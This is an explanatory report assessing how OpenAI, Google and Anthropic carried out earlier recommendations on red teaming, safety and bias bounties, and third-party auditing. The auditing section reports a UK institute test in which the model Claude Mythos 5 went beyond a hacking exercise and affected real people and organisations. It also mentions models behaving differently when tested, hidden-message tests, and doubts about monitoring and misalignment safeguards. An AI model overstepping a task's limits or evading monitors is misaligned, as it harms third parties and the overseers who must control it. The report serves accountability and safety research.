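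OpenAI started recruiting outsiders to red-team GPT-4 in the month the model finished training. It named 41 of them, including Andrew Lohn, a coauthor of the 2020 report. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that the testers mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries and a lot of higher education or industry experience, and that this had probably influenced which risks they looked for and how they interpreted them.

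Red teamers discovered, among other things, that GPT-4 could encode and decode text. OpenAI responded by testing whether one model could disguise a message that another could still read. The finding therefore led to a new measurement rather than a fix. This is a common and respectable outcome of red teaming, but it means that a long list of findings doesn't necessarily make a model much safer.

Ahmad and colleagues explain how a company can turn a few problems found by human testers into a repeatable test. Testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in the safeguards against misleading images, explicit images and images of self-harm. OpenAI gave GPT-4 some of the testers' requests and had it write many more like them. In ChatGPT, a language model passes the user's request on to DALL-E 3, so OpenAI also used GPT-4 to judge whether that language model refused the bad requests or rewrote them sufficiently.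 OpenAI could then run the same test on the next version without recruiting a new team.

### One release, from recruitment to repair

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes one red teaming campaign from beginning to end. GPT-4o can listen and talk, and it processes speech directly instead of converting it to text first. This created risks for which few established tests existed.

OpenAI's usual procedure is for its own teams to set the first priorities, based on what they expect a model to be able to do and on problems with earlier ones. OpenAI then brings in outsiders, who refine or widen the list. For GPT-4o the outsiders came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, a clear improvement on the narrow group that had tested GPT-4. They worked in four phases:

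1. Ten people tested early versions that were still in development, using speech and text, with one request and one reply at a time.
2. Thirty people tested versions with early safeguards, which could also take in images. They could now hold longer conversations.
3. Sixty-five people tested later versions with better safeguards, and OpenAI used the results to improve these further.
4. Sixty-five people tested near-final candidates by talking to them in real time through the iPhone app, as customers would.

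The red teamers' instructions were to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and try to defeat the safeguards as OpenAI built them. They found that in rare cases the model would unintentionally imitate the user's voice when it replied. This was unsettling, and software that can copy a voice is useful for fraud.

OpenAI trained the model on examples that used only approved voices, which it had created with actors. It also built a classifier, a separate program that checks the voice while the model is speaking and cuts the model off if the voice doesn't match the approved one.

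OpenAI then tested the fix internally, and the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice. About 4% of its alarms in English conversations, and 5% in other languages, were false, so it would end some harmless conversations. The model could still slip into the wrong voice, but OpenAI considered the remaining risk minimal because the classifier would end the conversation when this happened.

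This is roughly the process the 2018 report described as "discover and fix". Its weakness here is that outsiders found the flaw, but OpenAI tested its own fix. A perfect score on the company's own set of recordings is encouraging, but people outside the company will soon try things the set doesn't include. Final-phase testers used the product much as the public would, which helps a little. OpenAI was also still running external tests of the version for software developers when it published the card in August 2024.

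### Which version, and on what terms

Outside testers don't always see the model that the public gets. For GPT-4, they had early versions and then forerunners of the launch version. OpenAI tested the launch version internally on 10 March 2023, shortly before release. If a late change had created a new flaw, the outside testers could not have found it.

Early access has advantages too. Ahmad and colleagues point out that testing a model without safeguards reveals more about its basic abilities, and that the company can still act on what it learns. But later changes can make the findings obsolete, and such models are harder to use. The GPT-4 experts found the most basic version so awkward that OpenAI didn't focus on it. Testing the finished product gives the most realistic picture, but by then the public may be using it. It is sensible to test at several stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

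OpenAI set up a Red Teaming Network in September 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts*, 2023). The network was a pool of paid experts the company could call on for any model. OpenAI (2023) listed 26 fields of interest, from chemistry and child safety to linguistics. The GPT-4o testers reported expertise in the same 26 fields, so OpenAI may well have recruited many of them through the network. Members might work as little as five to ten hours a year, so the headcounts above do not show how much work each tester did.

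Members had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and the work could stay confidential indefinitely, though they could still publish their other research. OpenAI noted that it had published many red teaming findings itself. Some secrecy is justified, because a published method of defeating safeguards helps criminals until the company has blocked it. However, the same agreement can stop a tester from telling the public that OpenAI ignored a warning, which leaves the public dependent on the company to report criticisms of its own product.

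OpenAI's own specialists recognized part of this problem. Ahmad and colleagues wrote that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability of discovered risks", meaning that somebody other than the developer should help decide how bad a finding must be before the developer has to act. Neither the 2018 nor the 2020 recommendation on red teaming includes anything like this, which is arguably the biggest gap in both.

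### The dispute over testing time

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time and resources it gave to safety testing. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months, but o3, OpenAI's new reasoning model, for only days. The reported motive was to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester saying it was the time to be "more cautious, not less".

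When asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for handling severe risks. The spokesperson's answer did not include how many days testers had.

All these articles rest on the Financial Times's reporting, so they count as one piece of evidence. That evidence is fairly strong, because eight people are unlikely to have misunderstood in the same way. The comparison between GPT-4 and o3 is weaker. Six months is close to the whole interval between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, during which OpenAI repeatedly changed the model, whereas the figure for o3 seems to be the time evaluators had for their own tests. The report also covers safety testing in general, not only red teaming. Some of the work that took weeks in 2022 was faster by 2025, because OpenAI could reuse tests it had built from earlier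 campaigns.

Even so, faster methods can't fully explain the complaint, because the sources described the testing as less thorough as well as quicker. Only a year earlier, outside testers had nearly four months to test GPT-4o. A tester with a few days can repeat known attacks, but has little time to learn how a new model behaves and invent better attacks, which benchmarks can't do.

Shorter testing hardly matters by the 2020 report's standard, because a short red teaming exercise still counts. It matters more by the 2018 report's standard. If OpenAI cut testing to release models sooner, it gave red teaming a lower priority than the release date at the time.

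### Automated attackers in 2026

Since then OpenAI has automated much of this work. The idea dates back to at least February 2022, when researchers published a method of red teaming one language model with another, but the scale is new. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100 chip to search automatically for "universal jailbreaks", attacks that work for many different harmful requests. The company said it had tested the model's safeguards more intensively than for any earlier release.

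Part of this effort was GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI built to attack its other models. *OpenAI unveils GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 against attacks* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company used it to train GPT-5.6 to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file and hopes that an AI system reading it will obey them. These attacks have become a bigger danger now that models can use browsers and other people's documents.

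People still take part in OpenAI's red teaming. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) mentions targeted red teaming of the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology. It also mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners on real uses of the model, which shouldn't count as red teaming unless the partners were trying to make the model misbehave. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used expert humans and external testers. It also planned to continue the automated attacks after release and, whenever somebody reported a jailbreak, to reproduce it, block it and test again. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked that attacks from earlier rounds no longer worked and ran new ones with its latest automated attackers. It also reported in its safety overview that Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 to difficult requests written by human red teamers.

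Continuous testing addresses one of the older criticisms, that a company tests a model once and then keeps changing it. Automation also spares people from reading disturbing material. But 700,000 hours of computing are hard to compare with four months of work by a hundred experts. An automated attacker can try far more variations, and is probably best where software can easily recognise success, such as when a model gives a forbidden answer. It is less clear that one would have flagged GPT-4o for answering in the user's voice. Ahmad and colleagues foresaw that as models become more expert, the people judging their answers need to know more too. OpenAI seems to accept that it still needs outsiders. ITPro reported that the company planned to hire specialist red teaming organisations because its models' cyber abilities were improving so fast. On one set of hacking exercises, scores had risen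 from 27% to 76% in a few months.

OpenAI **carried out** the 2020 recommendation on running exercises. It tested successive models from 2022 until at least the end of 2026, mostly with outsiders it had no obligation to invite. It probably carried out the 2018 request too. It used more than 100 testers for one model, which is extensive, and it fixed problems, but the 2025 reports are a reason to doubt that it always gave testing priority.

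### Sharing the methods

Under the second half of the 2020 recommendation, labs should share best practices and tools. They can do that without publishing everything their testers find, so OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements don't count against the company here.

By November 2024, OpenAI had described its red teaming in documents on six models or model families, from DALL-E 2 to o1. The paper by Ahmad and colleagues is OpenAI's most useful publication on the subject for other developers because it covers decisions such as whom to recruit, which version of the model to give them, what to tell them and how they should record results. An appendix lists areas to test, with starting questions. Ahmad and colleagues cite the 2020 report and thank Brundage for advice.

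The record on tools is more mixed. In March 2023 OpenAI released Evals, open-source software with templates for testing models. OpenAI pointed applicants to examples that measure whether a model can persuade another to give it money or pass secret messages. This is closer to benchmark evaluation than to red teaming, though red teamers can add their findings to it. OpenAI's research paper *GPT-Red* (2026) describes its automated attacker, but the company keeps the model itself for internal use. Few people would want it released, since criminals could also use it to break safeguards. The 2020 paper allowed for this kind of difficulty by suggesting that companies share whatever wasn't proprietary.

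OpenAI **carried out** this half as well. It has done less about the professional community that the 2020 report suggested. Members of its Red Teaming Network can discuss general practices and findings with one another, which resembles part of the idea, but OpenAI chooses them, pays them and decides what they test. A community spanning several companies could have compared how different labs treated similar warnings. Its absence doesn't affect the verdict, because the community was only a suggestion.

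### Google and Anthropic

Google had an AI red team by 2023 and published an account of it that year, *Google's AI Red Team: The Ethical Hackers Making AI Safer*. Ahmad and colleagues cited the account as an example of a company adopting red teaming when releasing AI systems and publishing its practices. The account supports a verdict of at least **carried out in part** on both halves of the recommendation. A higher verdict would require evidence of how many people tested the models Google released afterwards, how long they had and what the company changed as a result, which an account from 2023 can't provide.

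Anthropic published its methods earlier than OpenAI did. Its 2022 paper *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* covers methods and lessons learned, and three of its authors, Jack Clark, Amanda Askell and Dario Amodei, had worked on the earlier reports while at OpenAI. In April 2024 Anthropic described many-shot jailbreaking, a way of overcoming a model's safeguards, and in June it published a piece on the difficulties of red teaming. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* cites the jailbreaking work, so at least some of this knowledge passes between competitors, as the 2020 authors had hoped.

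Anthropic therefore followed the report's recommendation on sharing. These publications show that it red-teamed some of its models, but not that it red-teamed each new one, so the safest verdict on running exercises is again at least **carried out in part**.

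## Bounties for bias and safety flaws

Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2020 that AI developers try bounties for finding biased and unsafe behaviour. Bounties are usually open to anyone, so they can turn up problems that the red teamers a lab has chosen are not able to find.

### Security, safety and bias

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run bounty programmes now, but much of the money is for conventional security bugs, which the recommendation doesn't cover.

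Bounties can cover security, safety or bias, and a system can have one kind of flaw without the others. A security bounty pays for flaws in the software, accounts and servers around a model, such as a bug that lets customers open a stranger's chat history. A safety bounty pays for evidence that the AI system itself can behave dangerously, for example that a chatbot will give detailed help with a biological weapon despite its safeguards. A bias bounty pays for evidence that a system treats some groups worse than others, for example that speech recognition software makes twice as many mistakes with one regional accent.

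Some flaws are hard to classify as security or safety problems, especially in AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. If an instruction hidden in a web page makes an agent send its user's files to a stranger, the user has lost data, as in an ordinary hack, but the AI has also misbehaved. OpenAI pays for reports of such flaws under its safety programme, while Google pays for similar reports as security or abuse issues.

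### What the 2020 report asked for

Brundage and colleagues thought outsiders had too little incentive to look for bias and safety problems, and no formal process for reporting them. Journalists and civil society groups had uncovered much of what the public knew about biased AI. Some problems took serious work to find, such as racial bias in an algorithm that affected millions of patients. Ordinary users who noticed something wrong often went to social media or the press. Brundage and colleagues hoped more of these people would go to the company if it paid them and had a proper way to receive their reports.

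They asked developers only to "pilot" bias and safety bounties, and they listed six issues that anyone setting one up would have to settle:

1. How much to pay for problems of different severity.
2. How to solicit submissions and judge them.
3. How to disclose the problems people find, and to do so promptly.
4. What interface people should use to report problems in a system that is already in use.
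5. How to handle the reports and put fixes into effect.
6. How to avoid perverse incentives.

They feared that badly specified bounties might create perverse incentives, for example by drawing people into unproductive work and so damaging the supply of talent. They also warned that there might be too few bounty hunters to give much assurance, and that some flaws are hard to find even with a reward.

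Two other details affect how we should judge the labs. The paper specifies in a footnote that it means public programmes, though it acknowledges that the security industry also has private ones. It also says that a developer might sensibly pay for a report of a problem it can't yet fix, because users benefit from accurate information about a system's faults.

### OpenAI's security bounty

OpenAI (2023) announced its first bug bounty on 11 April 2023, offering rewards of $200 to $20,000 for security flaws. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, the rules excluded issues with the content of the model's answers unless they had a further security impact that OpenAI could verify.

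OpenAI said it excluded model safety issues from its bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. It asked people to report them on a separate form. OpenAI had a point, since a programmer can often repair a faulty login page in an afternoon, whereas a model that gives dangerous advice may need further training, which can cause new problems elsewhere. But the 2020 report, which ten OpenAI employees coauthored, had considered problems with no ready fix and concluded that information about them could be worth paying for. The authors had wanted both a process for reporting safety flaws and an incentive to report them, and OpenAI's form provided only the process.

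OpenAI has since raised the rewards in its security bounty programme. In March 2025 it increased the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*), and by March 2026 it had rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That November it more than quadrupled the typical reward for flaws of medium severity or above. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, described the extra payments now available for well-documented reports and for loyal participants. These changes don't count towards the 2020 recommendation, but they show that OpenAI can run a large bounty programme.

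### Invitation-only contests for jailbreaks

Anthropic paid for safety flaws before OpenAI is known to have done so. In August 2024 it announced a bounty for universal jailbreaks. It said in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* that it was already paying invited researchers for safety problems in its released models, and that the new programme extended this to safeguards it had not yet released. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) therefore slightly overstated the case when it reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output.

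OpenAI held its own contests from July 2025, starting with OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025). Its contests and Anthropic's were similar:

| Announced or opened | Lab | System tested | Top reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Unreleased safeguards | $15,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Unreleased safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | $25,000 |
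| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6, then later models | $50,000 |

In each of its 2025 contests, OpenAI offered the top reward to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) also required that the prompt not set off the system's moderation. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five, all on biology.

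OpenAI chose participants from those who applied. It said it would also invite biology red teamers it had already vetted. All participants signed a non-disclosure agreement, which in 2025 covered the prompts, the model's answers, the findings and all communications. In July 2026 OpenAI turned the contests into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward, without disclosing whether anyone had won the earlier contests (OpenAI 2026).

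Anthropic's contests were also by invitation, and it published more about the effort spent on one of them. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to defeat a prototype that screened for knowledge useful in making weapons of mass destruction. They averaged about 16 hours each, with no guarantee of payment. Anthropic also ran a challenge with the bounty company HackerOne on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes it as a test of the same kind of safeguard.

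The May 2025 contest ended on the 18th. Four days later Anthropic moved its participants to a new programme covering Claude Opus 4, according to an update to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). At the same time it began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media or other public forums, if they concerned biological threats. This was sensible because criminals can read the same forums.

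When Anthropic announced the 2024 bounty, it linked the bounty to voluntary commitments it had made through the White House and the G7. Those commitments are a more obvious influence than the 2020 report, although the idea could have reached them from the report.

### OpenAI's public safety bounty

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty to the public. It covers harmful actions by AI agents, for example when an attacker has hijacked one; leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about how its models reason; and ways around the company's account controls, such as bans.

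Only the first group clearly fits the 2020 paper's sense of safety. A leak of trade secrets mostly hurts OpenAI. The account controls matter more to the public, since a banned fraudster who regains access may hurt others, but a flaw in them is in OpenAI's website rather than in how its models behave.

The programme excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI leaves to its private contests. It may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and specific steps would fix them. These conditions are a softer version of the 2023 objection that safety problems are not discrete bugs. To earn the maximum of $7,500, a researcher must show that a severe problem is consistently reproducible and recommend clear steps for dealing with it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The security bounty's maximum was already more than 13 times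 as high.

Someone who finds a serious security flaw can often sell it to criminals, so OpenAI has to compete with them. There may be less of a market for reports that an agent behaves badly, so the difference in pay doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI cares 13 times as much about security. Still, a skilled researcher deciding how to spend a month would notice the difference in pay.

### Google's rewards for AI products

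Google extended its bug bounties to AI products in October 2023 and published a table of what qualified. It would pay for reports of attacks that changed a victim's account, extracted sensitive training data or stole the exact weights of a confidential model (Google, 2023). It would not pay for reports of jailbreaks, or of false or misleading answers that users produced in their own sessions, but it accepted these reports through a separate channel.

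Two years later Google set up a dedicated programme for AI. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that researchers had already earned more than $430,000 for flaws in Google's AI products. The highest listed reward was $20,000, for attacks that altered a victim's account or data in a major product such as Search or the Gemini apps. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gave a higher maximum, which probably includes bonuses.

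The new programme again excluded jailbreaks, and also "alignment issues", where a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. SecurityWeek quoted Google as saying that a vulnerability reward programme was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google preferred users to report these issues inside the product, so that the report would include the model, the context and other technical details.

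Those details are useful to engineers, and most people who see a bad answer will more readily press a button than fill in a form on a bounty site. But reports made with the button are unpaid, so it gives nobody a financial reason to spend three weeks looking for a subtle problem. Google can afford to pay for that work, since it awarded more than $17 million across all its reward programmes in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

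### The missing bias bounties

None of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic programmes described above is meant to reward reports of bias. A researcher who showed that ChatGPT gave worse medical advice to one ethnic group would have no obvious claim to a reward from OpenAI, unless the company made an exception.

Other organisations did try bias bounties. In July 2021, about 15 months after the report appeared, Twitter, which had no author on the report, offered researchers rewards for finding biases in its image-cropping algorithm. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) presents Twitter's contest alongside the case for bias and safety bounties.

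*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), a survey that cites the 2020 report, also mentions bounties from the US Defense Department and the groups Bias Buccaneers and Humane Intelligence. Twitter showed that a company could pilot a bias bounty quickly. Its task was easier than OpenAI's would be, because a cropping algorithm does one thing and anyone can compare its results, whereas people disagree about what would count as bias in a chatbot's answer to a political question. But OpenAI or Google could have limited a pilot to one product and one kind of unfairness.

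### How OpenAI's programme handles the six design issues

OpenAI's public safety bounty is the closest any coauthoring lab has come to the programme described in the 2020 paper. It addresses some of the paper's six issues better than others.

| Design issue | OpenAI's public safety bounty | Assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay rates | Up to $7,500 for severe problems; OpenAI has discretion over amounts | Partly settled |
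| Soliciting and judging reports | Public programme on Bugcrowd; safety and security teams assess reports together | Settled |
| Disclosure | Same basic rules as the security bounty, which in 2023 banned publication | Weak |
| Reporting interface | One place for reports, but not for jailbreaks or bias | Partly settled |
| Fixes | Researchers suggest remedies; OpenAI's announcement has no timetable for acting on them | Partly settled |
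| Perverse incentives | Hijacking an agent must work at least half the time; trivial jailbreaks earn nothing | Mostly settled |

In its rules against trivial reports, OpenAI favours problems with a clear remedy. This gives researchers less reason to look for problems that nobody knows how to fix, which may be the most important ones.

### Do private contests provide broad scrutiny?

The 2020 recommendation was meant to produce "broad-based scrutiny" of AI systems. An invitation-only contest can provide intense scrutiny, but it limits who takes part and what they look for. OpenAI's biology contests reward prompts that defeat one set of safeguards, not the discovery of dangers that OpenAI hasn't thought of.

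Confidentiality is a further problem. If many capable people try to break a safeguard and fail, that is good evidence for a developer's claim that it works, but only if outsiders know how many tried and for how long. Anthropic published those figures for its prototype. If a contest's findings are all confidential, they can help OpenAI improve its models, but nobody else can use them to check its claims about those models. Brundage and colleagues anticipated this when they warned that bounties would provide little assurance without explicit policies for handling submissions.

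Some of these restrictions have good reasons. Publishing a working method of extracting weapons advice is dangerous, and it makes sense for a lab to know who is looking for one. Anthropic said that it limited participation so it could give timely feedback, which is plausible given what has happened to open programmes since. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty, after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). A public bounty for jailbreaks could attract even more invalid submissions.

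These reasons are much weaker for bias. Publishing evidence that a model favours some job applicants over others doesn't help anyone build a weapon, and a lab could discourage worthless reports by requiring solid statistics. A company that can run a private contest on biological weapons could probably run a public one on hiring bias.

OpenAI **partly carried out** the recommendation on bounties. It had piloted safety bounties by the end of 2025, more than five years after the report, but there is no sign of a bias bounty. The public programme of 2026 is closer to the recommendation but doesn't include a bounty for bias.

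The verdict for Google is **not carried out**, though it is a close call. Google pays for reports of some attacks that make an AI product harm its user, which OpenAI would call a safety issue. But it explicitly excludes harmful answers and alignment problems, and its published scope does not cover bias. The verdict for Intel is also **not carried out**, with less confidence, because a small pilot by a chip maker could easily have gone unnoticed. Anthropic, the comparison case, did about as much as OpenAI and started earlier.

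### Legal protection and reporting routes

Many researchers test AI systems without being invited or expecting a reward. They may break a company's terms of use and risk losing their accounts or being threatened with legal action. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* notes that academics and journalists who uncover harms have limited access to the systems and often have a hostile relationship with the developers. Bounties work better when researchers don't fear a lawsuit, but neither the 2018 nor the 2020 report makes a recommendation on legal protection, so this section gives no verdict on it.

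One remedy is a "safe harbour", a company's promise not to take legal action against people who do research in good faith. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's security bounty rules includes one for researchers who follow its guidelines, which forbid accessing other people's accounts and destroying data, among other things. However, Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith. The rules also exclude jailbreaks and harmful content from the bounty and ask people to report them by email, so it is unclear whether the promise protects people who test the model's behaviour.

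In 2023 OpenAI forbade researchers to disclose the flaws they submitted. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told TechTarget that this was "shortsighted". She said that the best researchers refuse such terms when payment isn't guaranteed, and that the public should learn of any flaw OpenAI decides not to fix. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. Its rules set no deadline of their own for giving this, although they also refer researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. In computer security, companies are commonly given a fixed period, after which the discoverer can go public. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) observed that AI had no comparable norm.

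Security researchers also share a public catalogue of known flaws, each with a CVE number. OpenAI can assign these numbers for its own products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour, and directs people to separate AI safety channels. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models therefore gets no CVE number from OpenAI, and whoever finds it may have to report it to each company separately.

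## Third-party auditing

An auditor checks whether a company's claims about its AI systems and conduct are true, whereas red teams and bounty hunters look for flaws in the systems. Brundage and colleagues defined auditing in 2020 as a structured assessment of whether an organisation's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles, regulations or norms.

An audit is different from an outside evaluation of a model. An evaluator might test whether a chatbot can explain how to grow a dangerous virus. An auditor would also check whether the company released the version that the evaluator tested, whether anyone acted on the results, and how easily a thief could copy the model's weights. A model can pass every outside test while the company breaks its own safety policy. Most of the outside scrutiny that labs have allowed so far has been evaluation.

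### What the 2020 report asked for

Brundage and colleagues accepted that developers have good reasons to keep some things private, such as trade secrets, personal data and methods that criminals could use. But a company can also use these reasons to avoid scrutiny. An auditor can look at the private material and tell everyone else whether the company's claims are accurate. They thought auditing could take at least four forms:

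1. An independent body audits companies, and the government gives it the power to police and punish them.
2. The government does all the auditing itself, with several agencies involved.
3. A private expert organisation, or a group of them, audits companies.
4. A company audits itself and publishes some of the results.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* asked only for a task force to study ways to conduct and fund third-party audits. The task force could decide which uses of AI to audit first, work out how to handle sensitive intellectual property, and balance standard methods with flexible ones. The paper suggested that the audited companies, the industry's largest firms or taxpayers could pay. It also mentioned a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and private bodies compete to design and run the detailed oversight.

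No such task force is known to have formed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), published almost six years later, is the closest thing to the report it would have produced. It sets out how audits should work and who might pay for them. Its authors come from more than two dozen organisations, including universities, think tanks and several groups that evaluate AI models. They include Girish Sastry and Cullen O'Keefe, who both signed the 2020 report as OpenAI employees. But no author is listed under OpenAI, Google, Intel or Anthropic, although the 2020 report called for developers to take part.

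Elizabeth (Beth) Barnes, who coauthored the 2020 paper, had a large influence on auditing by another route. She left OpenAI and founded METR, a nonprofit that has become the most prominent outside evaluator of frontier models.

### Testing models before release

METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and became independent in December 2023. Its first well-known work was on GPT-4. OpenAI gave the centre early versions of the model to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI published the results in its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which says that the model was ineffective at this. The report also says that the centre couldn't train the model further, which might have brought out hidden abilities, and never had the version released to the public.

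Governments also started testing models. The US and UK AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. They ran separate tests of its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and of how well its safeguards worked. They published their own technical report four weeks after the release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Their testing resembles the second form of audit on the 2020 list, except that the institutes examined a model rather than the company that made it.

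Critics thought there was far too little third-party auditing. A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong was titled *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. In the comments, someone from SecureBio, a group that assesses biological risks, said the organisation would like to test models before release and that a government mandate would be a great help. Without one, it was up to each lab to arrange a test. Another commenter was disappointed that, in voluntary commitments made at a recent international summit, labs had agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

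By 2025 pre-release evaluations were more common, but the labs still set the terms. METR tested the reasoning version of GPT-5 and sent OpenAI an interim report on 1 August 2025, shortly before the launch. OpenAI then reviewed METR's text. Lucas Sato of METR later wrote that the public version left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about the interim report. He said that these omissions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a document "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

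The dispute at OpenAI in April 2025 was about how many days testers had. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, explains why a longer test of the same kind would leave other problems unsolved. Apollo points out that outsiders usually got a nearly finished model shortly before release. By then the company may have been using it internally for months, and some of the worst accidents could happen during that time. The danger also depends on things that a test of the model can't reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every copy it is running. And a model may behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it.

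Outside testing can also cause problems. In 2026 the UK institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, tested Claude Mythos 5 on hacking exercises with internet access and without Anthropic's usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own report in August, although the episode reflected badly on both its testing methods and the model. The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

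### Four levels of assurance

After leaving OpenAI, Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works to establish audits of frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing*, its first major paper, defines such an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information. Testing a finished model through the interface customers use therefore doesn't count as an audit.

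Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Position in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The peak of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More about risks across the whole company, with greater access and less reliance on its word | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
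| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The levels differ mostly in how the auditor knows something. Suppose a lab says that it monitors every AI agent working on its internal code. At the bottom level, the auditor might read the lab's description of the monitoring and ask some questions. An auditor at the next level would expect to see records and interview the staff who run the monitoring. At the top level, the auditor would need to rule out that the lab had hidden a set of unmonitored agents and falsified the records.

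The best auditing practice in AI reached only the lowest level. Brundage and colleagues wrote that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. Most outside assessments used only public information and public products. Labs that granted more access usually did so under one-off contracts with undisclosed terms, and they could influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors published. Financial auditors, by contrast, work under standard rules and routinely see confidential records.

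The later paper asks for more than the 2020 report did. It recommends that auditors examine how a company makes safety decisions and protects its information, and that they choose their own methods rather than just confirm the company's. It also recommends that each finding expire when the facts it depends on change, because a lab may alter a model within days of an audit. The paper's assurance levels are a fair way to describe what labs do, but the 2020 report set no such standard, so a lab that falls short of AAL-2 may still have carried out the 2020 recommendation.

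### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has published several risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its models is low and gives its evidence. These reports are close to the fourth form of audit on the 2020 list, self-assessment with partial disclosure. Anthropic also asked METR to review them, which adds the third form, audit by a private expert body.

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work and found the redactions in the public version justified on balance. The following March, METR (2026) read the full report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed Anthropic's reasons for each kind of redaction. In May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report didn't adequately support its claim about the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR published both its original review and an updated one because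 it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

The October 2026 review examined whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic had said this risk was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

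METR agreed with the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. This matters because the models' limitations won't last. If the case for safety depends on a model being unable to do much harm, developers will need a new argument for the next model.

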